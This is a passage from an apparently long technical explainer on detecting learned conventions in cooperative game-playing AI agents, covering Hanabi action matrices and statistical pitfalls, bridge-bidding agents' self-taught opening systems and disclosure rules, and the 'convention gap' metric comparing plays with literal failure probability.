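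The number of hint tokens also limits what Bob can do. If Alice uses the last one, Bob has to play or discard, so both become more common after her hint, whatever she said. If she discards and brings the team back to eight tokens, Bob can't discard. These rules cause part of the difference between the rows of a matrix.

To detect a convention, researchers need to compare hints with equivalent literal content. On the first turn, a red hint and a blue hint might each touch only Bob's second card, while Alice's own hand contains neither colour. Taken literally, both hints give Bob the same amount of information. If he plays the card after a red hint but not after a blue one, the difference must come from something other than their literal content.

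### Common actions and rare ones

Unequal frequencies can mislead even without a shared cause, so researchers need to compare each row with the agent's overall rates. The comparison is fairer if it includes only turns when the reply was legal.

Mutual information has a different problem, which is that it gives more weight to common actions. In the previous section's invented four-row matrix, it totals 0.51 bits. The hint C2, which the agent follows with a particular discard 70% of the time, contributes only 0.08 bits. A partner's discard, which has no clear meaning, contributes 0.14 bits because it is four times as common. A researcher looking for rare codes should therefore examine each row separately.

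However, rare rows have few counts. If an agent plays its first card after eight of ten C4 hints, the measured rate is 80%, but a 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%.

Small samples also inflate mutual information, because chance differences between rows look like information. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives the standard correction, which in bits is approximately

(rows − 1)(columns − 1) / (2N ln 2),

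where N is the number of observations. For a table of ten hints and ten replies, this is 0.006 bits with 10,000 observations but 0.58 bits with 100. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) recommends correcting the estimate before deciding whether two variables are related, especially with 200 observations or fewer.

This limits how finely a researcher can divide the data to look for hidden conventions. Splitting 10,000 replies among 100 contexts leaves about 100 in each, few enough that half a bit of information can appear where there is none. The correction fails when the counts are too sparse. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), it made some estimates negative, which is impossible for mutual information. A researcher can also check an estimate by shuffling the replies at random within each context,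 which destroys any real link, and measuring how much information seems to remain.

### Moves from the same game

Moves from one game aren't independent, because they share a deck and a history. If all ten C4 hints came from two games, the 80% rate might reflect two unusual deals. Fukushima and Puphal therefore resample whole games. To apply this to a matrix built from 1,000 games, a researcher draws 1,000 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the percentages. After the researcher has done this many times, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

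Resampling games accounts for luck with the deck, but not for the choice of agents. Fukushima and colleagues simulated games among seven hand-written agents and found that plays failed 0.64 percentage points more often than literal information predicts. The interval for this excess was 0.49 to 0.79 points when they resampled games, and −0.16 to 2.18 points when they resampled agents, although seven agents are too few for a reliable interval. The result is solid for those seven agents but may not hold for others like them.

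### Searching many cells

If a researcher tests each of the matrix's 400 cells at the usual 5% level, about 20 will seem significant even if no action has any meaning. Fukushima and Puphal limit the expected share of false discoveries among their positive results to 5%. They also use half of the games to decide which situations to examine and the other half to measure them, so a pattern that appeared by chance in the first half isn't tested on the same games.

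Repeating an experiment is a similar check. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked eight kinds of play in turn, blocking one of them unexpectedly seemed to help the team, by 0.25 points more than a comparable random disruption. In a replication they had planned in advance, the benefit was 0.12 points. They conclude that the first figure was inflated because they had picked it from eight results.

A false pattern can also reappear when the simulation is rerun. Fukushima and colleagues simulated partners whose choices could convey nothing beyond their literal content, then divided the plays into 74 groups. Seven groups differed from the literal prediction at the 5% level, when chance would produce about four. One of these differences appeared again in six further runs with new seeds, but not in a preplanned replication of 200,000 games that used independently written code for the probabilities.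 The researchers could not explain the earlier results.

### Later replies and touched cards

A matrix of immediate replies leaves out hints that Bob may respond to several turns later. In agents trained with off-belief learning to level 5, Fukushima and Puphal examined cards that a player knew only by colour and held for at least one turn before playing. These plays failed about 62 percentage points less often than literal information predicts. The difference was only 6.4 points in a broader category that combined them with most other plays of cards hinted earlier.

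Researchers can find such responses by charting what Bob does on his second or third turn after a hint. They need to track the card rather than its position, since a card in fifth place moves to fourth when Bob discards an older one. They also need to account for what happened in between, because Alice may have hinted the card again. Recording just two earlier actions with each reply increases the chart from 400 cells to 8,000.

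Longer delays also give shared causes more opportunity to affect both actions. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) explains that mutual information between past and present actions includes information that comes from their shared history. It adds that conditioning on more of that history doesn't always give a clearer answer, because doing so can also add information that the past action and the history provide only together.

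Another remedy is to sort replies by what Bob knew about the card, including whether the hint touched it. If the pattern remains among cards with the same literal chance of success, literal information is less likely to explain it.

### Choosing what to show

Researchers can also create a false impression by choosing which agents and cells to print, such as the best agent beside its worst partner. Publishing the whole matrix for several training runs, with the number of times each action occurred, can correct this.

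A single training run could represent the main conventions fairly but be misleading about those for rare situations. Across five runs at each of levels 2 to 5, Fukushima and Puphal found that the most common patterns varied little. The large differences all occurred in situations that made up less than 1% of plays. In one of these, at level 3, the advantage over literal information ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 percentage points depending on the run.

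### What observation cannot settle

Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited games. Bob may be reading Alice's hints as instructions, or Alice may be exploiting a fixed habit of his, such as always playing his newest card after a hint. Fukushima and colleagues say that an unusually low failure rate can't distinguish these cases from each other, or from a third in which one player has adapted to a partner's habits but the partner hasn't adapted in return. They recommend interventions such as swapping partners. They treat a low failure rate as evidence of signalling but not of listening, in Lowe and colleagues' terms.

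Conditioning on Bob's entire history would rule out many common causes, because his policy has no other input. If he had seen the same things in two games until Alice gave different hints, a consistent difference in his replies would have to come from the hints. But the same history rarely recurs after the first few moves, so researchers have to group similar histories, and a detail they leave out when grouping may explain both the hint and the reply.

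In the false convention, even a perfect record of the history would not help, because Alice never hints R2 in state X. A Bob who ignores her and a Bob who obeys her would leave identical records. Janzing and colleagues show that when one variable is a copy of another, the conditional mutual information is always 0, even if the copy strongly influences the outcome. The 0 bits in that example therefore mean only that the hint doesn't improve the prediction, and Bob could still rely on it completely. Researchers usually switch off random moves before recording the games, which removes the accidental hints that might have distinguished the two Bobs.

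To find out, a researcher has to give Bob R2 in state X and see which card he plays. But that combination may never have occurred in his training, and Lowe and colleagues warn that networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to what a message means.

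## Bridge bidding: reading a signal from the hands behind it

A chart of replies defines a signal by what the partner does next. Researchers can also define it by the situations that lead a player to send it. Several studies of bridge do this, because bridge players use their bids to describe cards only they can see.

### The auction

In bridge, two partnerships of two compete. Each player is dealt 13 cards from an ordinary 52-card deck, and nobody sees anyone else's hand. The players hold an auction, then play the cards in 13 rounds called tricks.

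A bid names a number of tricks and either a trump suit, whose cards beat those of the other suits, or no trumps (NT). The number counts tricks beyond six, so 4♠ is an offer to win ten tricks with spades as trumps. There are 35 bids, from 1♣ to 7NT, and each bid in an auction must be higher than the last. Within a level, the order is clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades, no trumps. A player can also pass, double the stakes on an opponent's bid, or redouble. Once someone has bid, three passes in a row end the auction, and the last bid becomes the contract. The side that bid it gains points if it wins enough tricks and loses points if it doesn't, with large bonuses for high contracts such as 4♠.

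Partners therefore need to work out from the bids alone how high they can safely bid. A low bid is a possible contract, but it also describes the bidder's hand and leaves the opponents less room to describe theirs.

Players may make any legal bid with any hand, so a bid guarantees nothing about the cards. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, contrast this with Hanabi, where every hint has a fixed meaning. Bob can learn about Alice's cards from her bid only by knowing how she chooses her bids. That knowledge need not come from a convention. A stranger can guess that Alice has many spades if she opens the auction with 4♠, because otherwise the contract would probably fail, but would have no reason to guess that an opening bid of 1♦ was meant to show hearts.

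### Two meanings of a bid

A chart of P(next action | bid) works less well in bridge than in Hanabi because Bob sees his own cards, and his reply to 1♥ depends on them. He may pass with a weak hand, support hearts with a good one, or suggest another suit. The chart averages over all these hands, and passes dominate it. In the games of Tian and colleagues' agent, 57% of all calls were passes.

The alternative is P(hand | bid), the distribution of hands with which Alice makes the bid. Bob can work it out with Bayes' rule, as he does with hints in Hanabi.

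Researchers can measure this distribution directly for the first call of the auction. They deal thousands of random hands, let the agent open each one, and sort the hands by the opening it chose. There are too many possible hands to list, so they summarise each one by the length of its suits and its high-card points, bridge players' rough measure of strength. An ace counts 4, a king 3, a queen 2 and a jack 1. The deck contains 40 points, so an average hand has 10.

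Here is an example with invented figures, for an agent that opens 1♦ with 800 of 10,000 hands.

| Type of hand | All hands | Hands opened 1♦ |
|---|---|---|
| 10+ points, 5+ hearts | 1,000 | 720 |
| 10+ points, 0–4 hearts | 4,300 | 40 |
| 0–9 points, 5+ hearts | 800 | 40 |
| 0–9 points, 0–4 hearts | 3,900 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 |

Of the hands opened 1♦, 95% have five or more hearts, compared with 18% of all hands. The bid therefore shows hearts, although it names diamonds. "At least 10 points and five hearts" is a good short description, since it fits 90% of these openings.

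Conversely, the agent opens 1♦ with only 72% of the 1,000 hands that fit the description. An opponent can rely on the description after a 1♦ opening but can't rule out such a hand after a different opening.

The average of the hands behind a bid may match none of them. Suppose an agent opens 2♦ with either six hearts and two spades or two hearts and six spades, equally often. These hands average four hearts and four spades, but none has four of either suit. Separate ranges of 2–6 hearts and 2–6 spades also miss the rule. The researcher can see it only by charting the two suits together.

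A chart like this is evidence of signalling but not of listening, in Lowe and colleagues' terms. To check whether Bob listens, researchers can give him the same cards after different bids and compare his replies.

### Openings that agents taught themselves

Yeh and Lin (2016), in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two partners without human bids or human measures of a hand's strength. They generated 140,000 random deals, used 100,000 for training and split the rest between validation and testing. The opponents always passed. They scored each contract with double-dummy analysis rather than by playing out the cards. This analysis calculates how many tricks each side would win if everyone could see all the cards and played perfectly. They averaged the result over five ways of dealing the opponents' cards.

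They measured how far each final contract fell short of the best possible one, using International Match Points (IMPs), a compressed scale that tournaments use. Their best agents lost 2.70 IMPs per deal, compared with 3.00 for WBridge5, a championship-winning program that follows human conventions. In a longer version of the study under the same title, Yeh, Hsieh and Lin admit that the comparison is not entirely fair, because WBridge5 reserves some bids for competing with opponents, and those bids are no use when the opponents never bid.

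Tian and colleagues trained agents for the full auction, with two competing pairs, on 2.5 million random deals. They began with ordinary self-play, then added a search that changes both partners' policies together. At selected points in the auction, the program tries combinations of one player's bid and the partner's reply while keeping the opponents' policy fixed, then trains the network on the best one.

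The search helps when a pair is stuck with a poor convention that neither partner can improve on by changing it alone. Tian and colleagues demonstrate this in a small game in which one player sends seven binary signals to identify one of 128 numbers. Any code that gives each number its own sequence of signals earns a perfect score of 1. A standard learning method averaged 0.02. Another averaged 0.85, and joint search raised its solutions to 1.

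Yeh and Lin (2016) and Tian and colleagues (2020) each published a table listing their agent's opening bids beside those of Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC), a simple human system for casual partnerships. The table below combines the two. "Balanced" means that the cards are spread fairly evenly among the suits.

| Opening | SAYC | 2016 agent, silent opponents | 2020 agent, competing opponents |
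|---|---|---|---|
| 1♣ | 12+ points, 3+♣ | 11+ points | 10+ points |
| 1♦ | 12+ points, 3+♦ | 10+ points, 5+♥ | 8–18 points, under 4♥ and under 4♠ |
| 1♥ | 12+ points, 5+♥ | 12+ points, 5+♠ | 4–16 points, 4–6♥ |
| 1♠ | 12+ points, 5+♠ | 16+ points, balanced | 4–16 points, 4–6♠ |
| 1NT | 15–17 points, balanced | 12+ points, 6+♦ | 12–17 points, balanced |
| 2♣ | 22+ points | Not used | 6–13 points, 5+♣ |
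| 2♦ | 5–11 points, 6+♦ | Not used | 6–13 points, 5+♦ |
| 2♥ | 5–11 points, 6+♥ | 18+ points, 5–6♠ | 8–15 points, 5+♥ |
| 2♠ | 5–11 points, 6+♠ | Not used | 8–15 points, 5+♠ |

The 2016 agent opens 1♦ to show hearts and 1♥ to show spades. Each bid names a different suit from the one it shows, so an attempt to play the named contract can't explain these bids, which make sense only if the partner interprets them using the same convention.

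The expanded study also provides good evidence that another code would have worked. Yeh and colleagues trained versions of the agent that took their opening bid from a human system 10% of the time and otherwise chose their own. With a system called Natural-5542, the agent learned to open 1♥ with five or more hearts and 1♠ with five or more spades, so 1♥ showed a different suit than it did in the code the agent had developed without the human system. The agent trained with Natural-5542 lost an average of 2.707 IMPs, against 2.698 for the one that had developed its own code. That difference is smaller than the variation of about 0.02 that Yeh and Lin report for the original method.

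The 2020 agent's openings are closer to human ones, and Tian and colleagues call its system "semi-natural". Its 1♥ shows hearts and its 1♠ shows spades, but it makes both bids with much weaker hands than SAYC allows. The difference between the two agents is probably due in part to their opponents. People often open 2♥ with a weak hand to leave the other side less room to bid. The 2016 agent had no reason to learn such bids because its opponents never bid.

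These tables don't show how common each hand is. "4–16 points" could describe a bid that the agent makes equally often across that range, or one that it nearly always makes with 10 to 13. The descriptions also overlap. A hand with 10 points, five hearts, five clubs, two diamonds and one spade fits the 2020 agent's descriptions of 1♣, 1♥, 2♣ and 2♥. Even if all four descriptions are accurate, they don't predict which bid the agent will choose.

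Tian and colleagues chose one of their best models for the table. They had trained ten others with different seeds as opponents but did not publish those models' openings, so it is unclear how much of this system is typical of the method.

### Starting from a human system

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) started with an existing convention instead of letting the agents find one. They trained a network to imitate the program WBridge5, using a public set of one million deals in which WBridge5 bids according to SAYC. The network predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's calls on deals it had not seen.

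They then improved the network with search. Before choosing a call, the program generates possible hands for the other players, continues the auction from each of the most promising calls, and compares the double-dummy scores. The network learns to imitate the improved choices, and the cycle repeats. In one version, the simulated partner always bids like the original imitation of WBridge5. In the other, the partner bids like the current agent, so both players' bidding can change together.

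The researchers tested the agents on 10,000 deals, as a partner for WBridge5 and as a pair against it. The table gives the gain in IMPs per deal. In the first column, the gain is relative to a fourth copy of WBridge5 in the agent's seat.

| Agent | As WBridge5's partner | As a pair against WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Improved with a fixed partner, plus search during play | +0.48 | +0.56 |
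| Improved with its own copy, plus search during play | +0.12 | +0.85 |

The agent that trained with its own copy scored 0.29 IMPs more as a pair than the agent that trained with the fixed partner, but 0.36 less when it played with WBridge5. This resembles a comparison of self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. The first agent had apparently come to rely on understandings that WBridge5 didn't share. These could be new conventions or just a different idea of how much to risk, and we can't tell which from the scores. Training with the fixed partner discourages both, because a bid that the partner would misread scores badly in the search.

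A human expert, who was also one of the researchers, played 32 deals with the fixed-partner agent and with WBridge5, without being told which was which. The agent did better by 0.97 IMPs per deal, but the standard error was 0.76, so the test is too small to establish an advantage. The expert reviewed the hands and found that the agent followed SAYC and differed from WBridge5 in judgement rather than system.

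### The duty to disclose

Bridge players are not allowed to keep their conventions secret. Lockhart and colleagues explain that the rules entitle players to full information about their opponents' bidding system, so that they can interpret the bids correctly and adapt their own. In tournaments, partners disclose their agreements before play and explain them during the deal. Organisers also restrict which agreements partners can use. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) points out that a pair would gain an advantage by breaking the disclosure rule, because opponents who don't know about a code can't follow the signals.

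Trained agents can gain from undisclosed codes without anyone intending to cheat. Tian and colleagues' agent beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per deal (standard error 0.22) over 1,000 deals. An earlier self-play agent by Gong, Jiang and Tian won by 0.41 (standard error 0.27) over only 64 deals, so its lead could have been luck. WBridge5 had no description of either agent's system. Lockhart and colleagues warn that agents trained without reference to human play may win points by "confusing" WBridge5 with conventions it does not expect.

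They think their own agents gained less this way because the agents stayed fairly close to SAYC. To partly test whether the agents were exploiting weaknesses in WBridge5, they looked at the roughly 20% of deals on which one side never bid, whichever programs were playing. The best pair still gained 0.37 IMPs per deal on these. But they ignored the disclosure rules, as earlier studies had. More recent programs have also been tested against WBridge5. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) reports strong results against it from combining existing methods, and *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* (2024) reports a lead of 0.98 IMPs per deal over 10,000 deals. Such a lead measures how well a pair bids against an uninformed opponent, and an informed one might do better.

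To comply with the rule, someone would have to describe the learned policy in a form that opponents can use at the table. Publishing the network's weights would disclose the whole policy, but opponents couldn't use them during play. A description like "1♣ shows 10 or more points" is easy to use, but it leaves opponents at a disadvantage if the bidder's partner can infer more from the bid. A description is therefore good enough when an opponent who has read it can estimate the bidder's hand about as well as the partner can.

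To measure the partner's side of this comparison, Yeh and Lin gave the network five extra outputs and trained it to predict the partner's points and the length of each suit. They picked five auctions at random from those with at least four calls and compared the predictions made after the partner's second call with the partner's real hand. The predicted points were off by 0.03 to 1.4, and 16 of the 20 predicted suit lengths were within one card.

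Some of this accuracy comes from the player's own cards rather than the bids. A player who holds one heart knows that the other three players share twelve, and so expects the partner to have about four. The five examples don't include an estimate from the player's own cards alone, so they don't show how much the bidding added.

### After the opening bid

An opening table needs at most 36 rows, one for each bid and one for a pass, but the number of situations grows quickly after that. Even if the opponents always pass, there are 595 ways to make an opening bid and a higher reply, and 6,545 ways to make three bids in ascending order. Tian and colleagues put the number of possible auctions at 10^47 when all four players bid. Their agents' auctions typically lasted 6 to 15 calls, so an accurate opening table covers only a small part of what the partners tell each other.

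The meaning of an opening can depend on who has already passed. Yeh and Lin trained a separate network for each turn, so the second player can use 1NT differently from the first. In one of their five example auctions, the first player passes, the second opens 1NT, the first bids 2♠ and the second bids 4♥, which is the best contract for the pair. The first player held only two hearts, so the second probably had a long heart suit. In the opening table, however, 1NT shows at least six diamonds. The second player may have held both long suits, but such hands are rare, and it seems more likely that 1NT had a different meaning after a pass.

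Researchers can chart the hands behind a later bid by conditioning on the whole auction. Lockhart and colleagues' search already contains a way to do it:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random.
2. Go through the calls that the other players have made. For each one, calculate how likely the policy was to make it with the imagined hand, and keep the deal with that probability.
3. Repeat until enough deals survive. The surviving hands are a sample from P(hand | auction).

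If the second step uses the agent's own policy, a researcher or an opponent could in principle work out what any bid means when it occurs, without a complete table. In unusual auctions, however, almost every imagined deal is rejected. During play, the program tries up to 100,000 deals, and if 100 or fewer pass, it ignores the search and relies on its network. The sample is therefore smallest for the rare bids that most need explaining. Someone also still has to summarise the sampled hands in words.

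Whoever writes the summary should test it on fresh deals and report accuracy separately for openings and later bids, because overall accuracy can hide poor predictions of later bids. In a hypothetical case, 60% of an agent's calls are passes, which the summary always predicts; 10% are openings, which it predicts 95% of the time; and 30% are later bids, which it predicts 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, although it gets 30% of the later bids wrong.

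## The convention gap: comparing play with literal information

In Hanabi, the rules guarantee that hints are true, so researchers can calculate how risky each play was on literal information alone, then count how often the risky ones fail. If plays that look risky almost always succeed, the player has probably learned more from the partner's choice of hints than their literal content. Bridge has no such baseline because a bid guarantees nothing about the bidder's cards, so researchers have to infer its whole meaning from the hands on which players make it.

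### What players know about the cards they play

Hu and colleagues grouped the cards played by agents trained with off-belief learning (OBL) by whether the agent knew both the colour and the rank, only the colour, only the rank, or neither. An agent could know these from hints or from counting visible cards. Level 1 OBL agents knew both for over 60% of the cards they played. This share was much larger than for other agents, and it fell at higher OBL levels.

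A card known only by rank can be certain to fit, and not only when it is a 1 at the start of the game. If the red and green stacks have both reached 2 and a player knows that a card is either a red 3 or a green 3, the card will fit either way. The chart groups this card with a 3 that would fit on only one of the five stacks.

Level 1 agents also played some cards without knowing either property. Hu and colleagues explain that these agents give so many hints that they often run short of hint tokens. Late in the game, if the team has more than one life left and a new card has a good chance of being useful, the agent may play one or two cards blind. These are gambles on the literal odds, so they don't require a code.

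SAD agents played "blindly" even more often. The chart counts plays but not their outcomes, so it can't show whether a play was a gamble or one the partner had signalled. To tell these apart, researchers need to know the exact risk of each play and whether it failed.

### The literal failure probability

Fukushima and colleagues call this risk the literal failure probability. They consider every hand that the player could be holding, given the hints and the visible cards, and calculate

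p = (weight of the hands in which the played card does not fit) / (weight of all possible hands).

A hand's weight is the number of ways to draw it from the cards the player can't see. For example, if two blue 4s and one blue 5 are unseen, a hand with a blue 4 in one position and no other blue 4 or 5 has twice the weight of the same hand with the blue 5 in that position.

In the worked example, Bob knows from hints that one of his cards is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. Alice's hand and the discard pile together contain one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. Bob drew his other cards after the hints, so he knows nothing about them and they don't affect the calculation.

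| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies Bob can see | Unseen copies | Fits now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 (on the stack) | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 (one on the stack) | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight unseen copies don't fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If hints had also identified another card in Bob's hand as a blue 4, only one blue 4 would be left for this card. The failure probability would then be 5/7, or about 71%.

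Fukushima and colleagues calculated this probability for 100,545 plays by people and hand-written programs. None of the 70,182 plays with a probability of zero failed, and none of the 1,329 with a probability of 100% succeeded. This is a useful check on the software, because a single exception would have meant an error in how it applied the rules or read the game records.

### From risk to the convention gap

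The convention gap is the average literal failure probability of a group of plays minus the share that actually failed:

gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ,

where N is the number of plays, pᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if that play failed and 0 if it succeeded. Fukushima and Puphal illustrate this with five plays whose literal risks are 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%. The average risk is 40%. If one of the five fails, the actual rate is 20%, so the gap is +20 percentage points.

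The gap cannot exceed the average literal risk, so it is small for cautious players. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit has a gap of zero, however much the partner's hints conveyed. The gap also covers only plays, so a convention for protecting 5s from being discarded could help the team a great deal without increasing it.

### When the gap must be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

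1. The shuffle is fair, so every order of the deck is equally likely.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results. Two decks that would give the same result, such as a red hint touching only the second card, must make the partner equally likely to choose that hint.
3. The player acts only on the game record, with no outside information such as a chat message or a glimpse of the deck.

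A partner meets the second condition by picking one of Bob's five positions at random and naming the colour or rank of the card there. The chance of a red hint then depends only on how many cards it touches, which Bob can see.

The proof uses a list of every shuffled deck that could have produced exactly what Bob has seen so far. The first condition makes these decks equally likely at the start. The second means that Alice would have made her choices with the same probability whichever listed deck was the real one, and the third means the same for Bob's own moves, including his decision to play this card. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies each deck's probability by the same number, so the decks remain equally likely.

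The literal failure probability is the share of these decks in which the card fails, so under the three conditions it is also the true chance of failure. Individual plays succeed or fail by luck, but the differences between the outcomes and the probabilities average out over many games.

The proof holds if researchers select plays by anything Bob knew when he made them, but not if they select by how the game turned out. Keeping only high-scoring games would remove many failures and could produce a positive gap even with a partner whose hints were random.

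To test the calculation, Fukushima and colleagues simulated 12 combinations of players and partners that met all three conditions. Over about 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 percentage points (standard error 0.02), so the method doesn't seem to produce a gap by itself.

### Why a positive gap does not prove a convention

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a gap that persists over many games means that the second condition fails. The partner's choices must depend on the hidden cards in some way beyond the literal results of those choices, though not necessarily through a convention.

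Suppose Alice hints only at playable cards, while Bob ignores her reasons for hinting and plays any card whose literal risk of failing is below 50%. A card she hints never fails if he plays it straight away, even if its literal risk was 40%. Bob therefore has a positive gap on these plays without inferring anything from her choice of hints. When Fukushima and colleagues simulated partners who hint playable cards, the gaps ranged from +1.15 to +15.50 percentage points, with the highest coming from a program that plays the card its partner hinted.

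Games between people and programs show how much the gap depends on the partner's hints. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games that Eger and colleagues recorded in 2017, in which 228 people played with one or more of three hand-written programs. Two of the programs, Full and Intentional, choose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, tells the person something they don't already know, without taking into account how they will respond.

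| Partner | Literal risk of people's plays | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took about the same literal risk with all three programs but failed much more often with Outer. Two participants made 53% of the plays, so the researchers also compared each person's own results. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. The programs used fixed rules, so these large gaps did not require partners to adjust to each other.

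A gap near zero also doesn't prove that the partner conveyed nothing, because positive and negative gaps can cancel out. When a level 1 OBL agent moved first in games with a level 5 agent, its gap was −19.5 on cards that no hint had touched and +2.5 on cards that one hint had touched. It made far more plays with cards that one hint had touched, so its overall gap was only +0.1.

### The gap at each level and between people

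Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap in 1,000 games by one network at each OBL level, playing with a copy of itself. They also analysed 9,017 plays by 155 people in 425 games on the website hanab.live.

| Players | Average literal risk | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 (1.3 to 1.8) |
| OBL level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 (12.1 to 12.7) |
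| OBL level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 (16.6 to 17.2) |
| OBL level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 (19.5 to 20.2) |
| OBL level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 (21.3 to 22.0) |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 (24.5 to 27.8) |

The small gap at level 1 is expected. Although these agents learn to ignore the reasons behind their partners' actions, they still give helpful hints, so their choices depend on which cards their partners hold.

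From level 2 to level 5, the failure rate hardly changes, and the gap grows because the agents make plays that are riskier judged by literal information alone. Fukushima and Puphal found that cards touched by exactly one hint made up 39% of plays at level 1 and 61% at level 5. The average literal risk of these plays rose from 12.8% to 37.3%, while their failure rate fell from 7.8% to 2.9%. Higher-level agents therefore often play a card after one hint when a literal player would wait for a second.

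The table covers only one training run per level, so Fukushima and Puphal also measured five networks at each of levels 2 to 5. The gap at level 5 averaged +21.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the gap rose at each step from level 2 to level 5 in all five sets of networks.

People had a larger gap than the level 5 agent but averaged 18.5 points per game to its 24.2. They took more literal risk and failed more often. The gap therefore doesn't measure skill.

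Some of the best evidence that people use the extra information comes from the cards they chose not to play. For each turn when someone played a card, Fukushima and colleagues identified the card in that hand with the lowest literal risk. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the cards people played. The most recently hinted cards would have failed 26.7% of the time, so a habit of playing them doesn't explain people's success.

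### Which plays produce the gap

Fukushima and Puphal then broke the gap down by situation. They began with five situations defined in advance, which had already shown that level 5 uses colour hints much more than level 1 does to get cards played. The table also gives the gap in each situation. The last two columns give each situation's contribution to the overall gap, which is its gap multiplied by its share of plays.

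| When the player played the card | Gap, level 1 | Gap, level 5 | Gap, people | Contribution, level 5 | Contribution, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint touched it | +1.0 | +40.3 | +40.9 | 16.3 | 11.9 |
| Right after a number hint touched it | +3.7 | +11.9 | +20.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| After an earlier hint had touched it | +1.3 | +6.4 | +16.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| No hint had touched it, newest card | −13.9 | +23.5 | +48.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
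| No hint had touched it, older card | −9.8 | +18.3 | +43.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

At level 5, 75.1% of the gap comes from plays the agent makes straight after a colour hint touches the card. These make up 40.4% of its plays. Based on literal information alone, they have a 41.1% risk of failure, because the hint does not give the rank, but only 0.8% of them fail. The difference is 40.3 percentage points, with an interval of 39.7 to 40.9. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that, to a first approximation, the agents have gradually adopted one rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable.

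Level 5's success after colour hints depends on a partner who chooses them in the same way, as its games with level 1 show. Level 1 often gives colour hints for other reasons, but level 5 still plays many of the hinted cards straight away. Its failure rate on these plays rises from 0.8% to 13.3%, and its gap on them falls to +14.1. The pair averages 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself. Another rule could have served the same purpose, as the number hints of agents trained with Other-Play show.

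The negative gaps on untouched cards at level 1 can probably be explained without a convention. If a partner tends to hint at playable cards, the untouched cards are less likely to be playable than literal information suggests. At level 5, the gap on untouched cards is positive. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the agent may be inferring from its partner's silence that the newest card is safe, since the partner might have acted if it had been dangerous.

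### Letting the data define the situations

Five situations can't capture finer rules, such as one that applies only to the newest card. For a more detailed breakdown, Fukushima and Puphal described every play by six features:

- what the partner had just done, and whether a hint touched this card or another
- whether the hinted colour or rank was useful on the stacks at that moment
- which kinds of hint had touched the card, and in what order
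- how long ago the last of them was
- whether the card was the newest in the hand
- how many hint tokens the team had.

They pooled the games of all five networks at each of levels 2 to 5, giving 124,034 plays at level 5, then defined the categories on half of the games and measured them on the other half. Every category also needed enough plays to estimate its gap to within about 5 percentage points. The minimum is

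n = (1.96 s / 0.05)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between outcome and literal risk. It works out at 139 plays for level 5. Rarer combinations lost one detail at a time, starting with the number of tokens, until they were common enough to measure.

At level 5 this produced 105 categories. On the held-out games, they accounted for 57% of the variation in how far plays departed from their literal risk, compared with 21.5% for the original five situations. One of the largest categories contained plays of the newest card straight after a colour hint touched it. Its gap was +56.8 points (interval 56.4 to 57.2). The gap was slightly larger, at about 62 points, for cards known only by colour and played later, so the hint didn't lose its extra meaning with time.

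At levels 2 and 3, the most informative feature was whether the card was the newest in the hand. At levels 4 and 5, it was whether the card had received only colour hints. This fits a rule that begins with newly drawn cards and later spreads to others, though the categories alone don't prove that the rule developed this way.

These categories contain only cards that the agent decided to play. A gap of +56.8 means that such plays succeed far more often than their literal risk predicts. The gap doesn't measure how often the agent plays the card after that hint, so researchers also need a conditional action matrix to describe a signal.

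### The peak in the middle of the game

Fukushima and Puphal also divided the games into blocks of five turns. At level 5, the gap was +6.8 in the opening block, peaked at +36.7 in the block starting on turn 20, and fell to about +4 to +6 near the end. The failure rate stayed between 1.9% and 3.2%, so the peak came from agents choosing to play cards that were riskier judged by literal information alone.

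The gap is probably largest in the middle of the game because agents then know less about many useful cards and have more to gain from a signal. In the opening, they can play 1s safely on literal information, and near the end they can often identify a card from hints and counting. A small gap in the opening therefore doesn't mean that the agents have no opening conventions.

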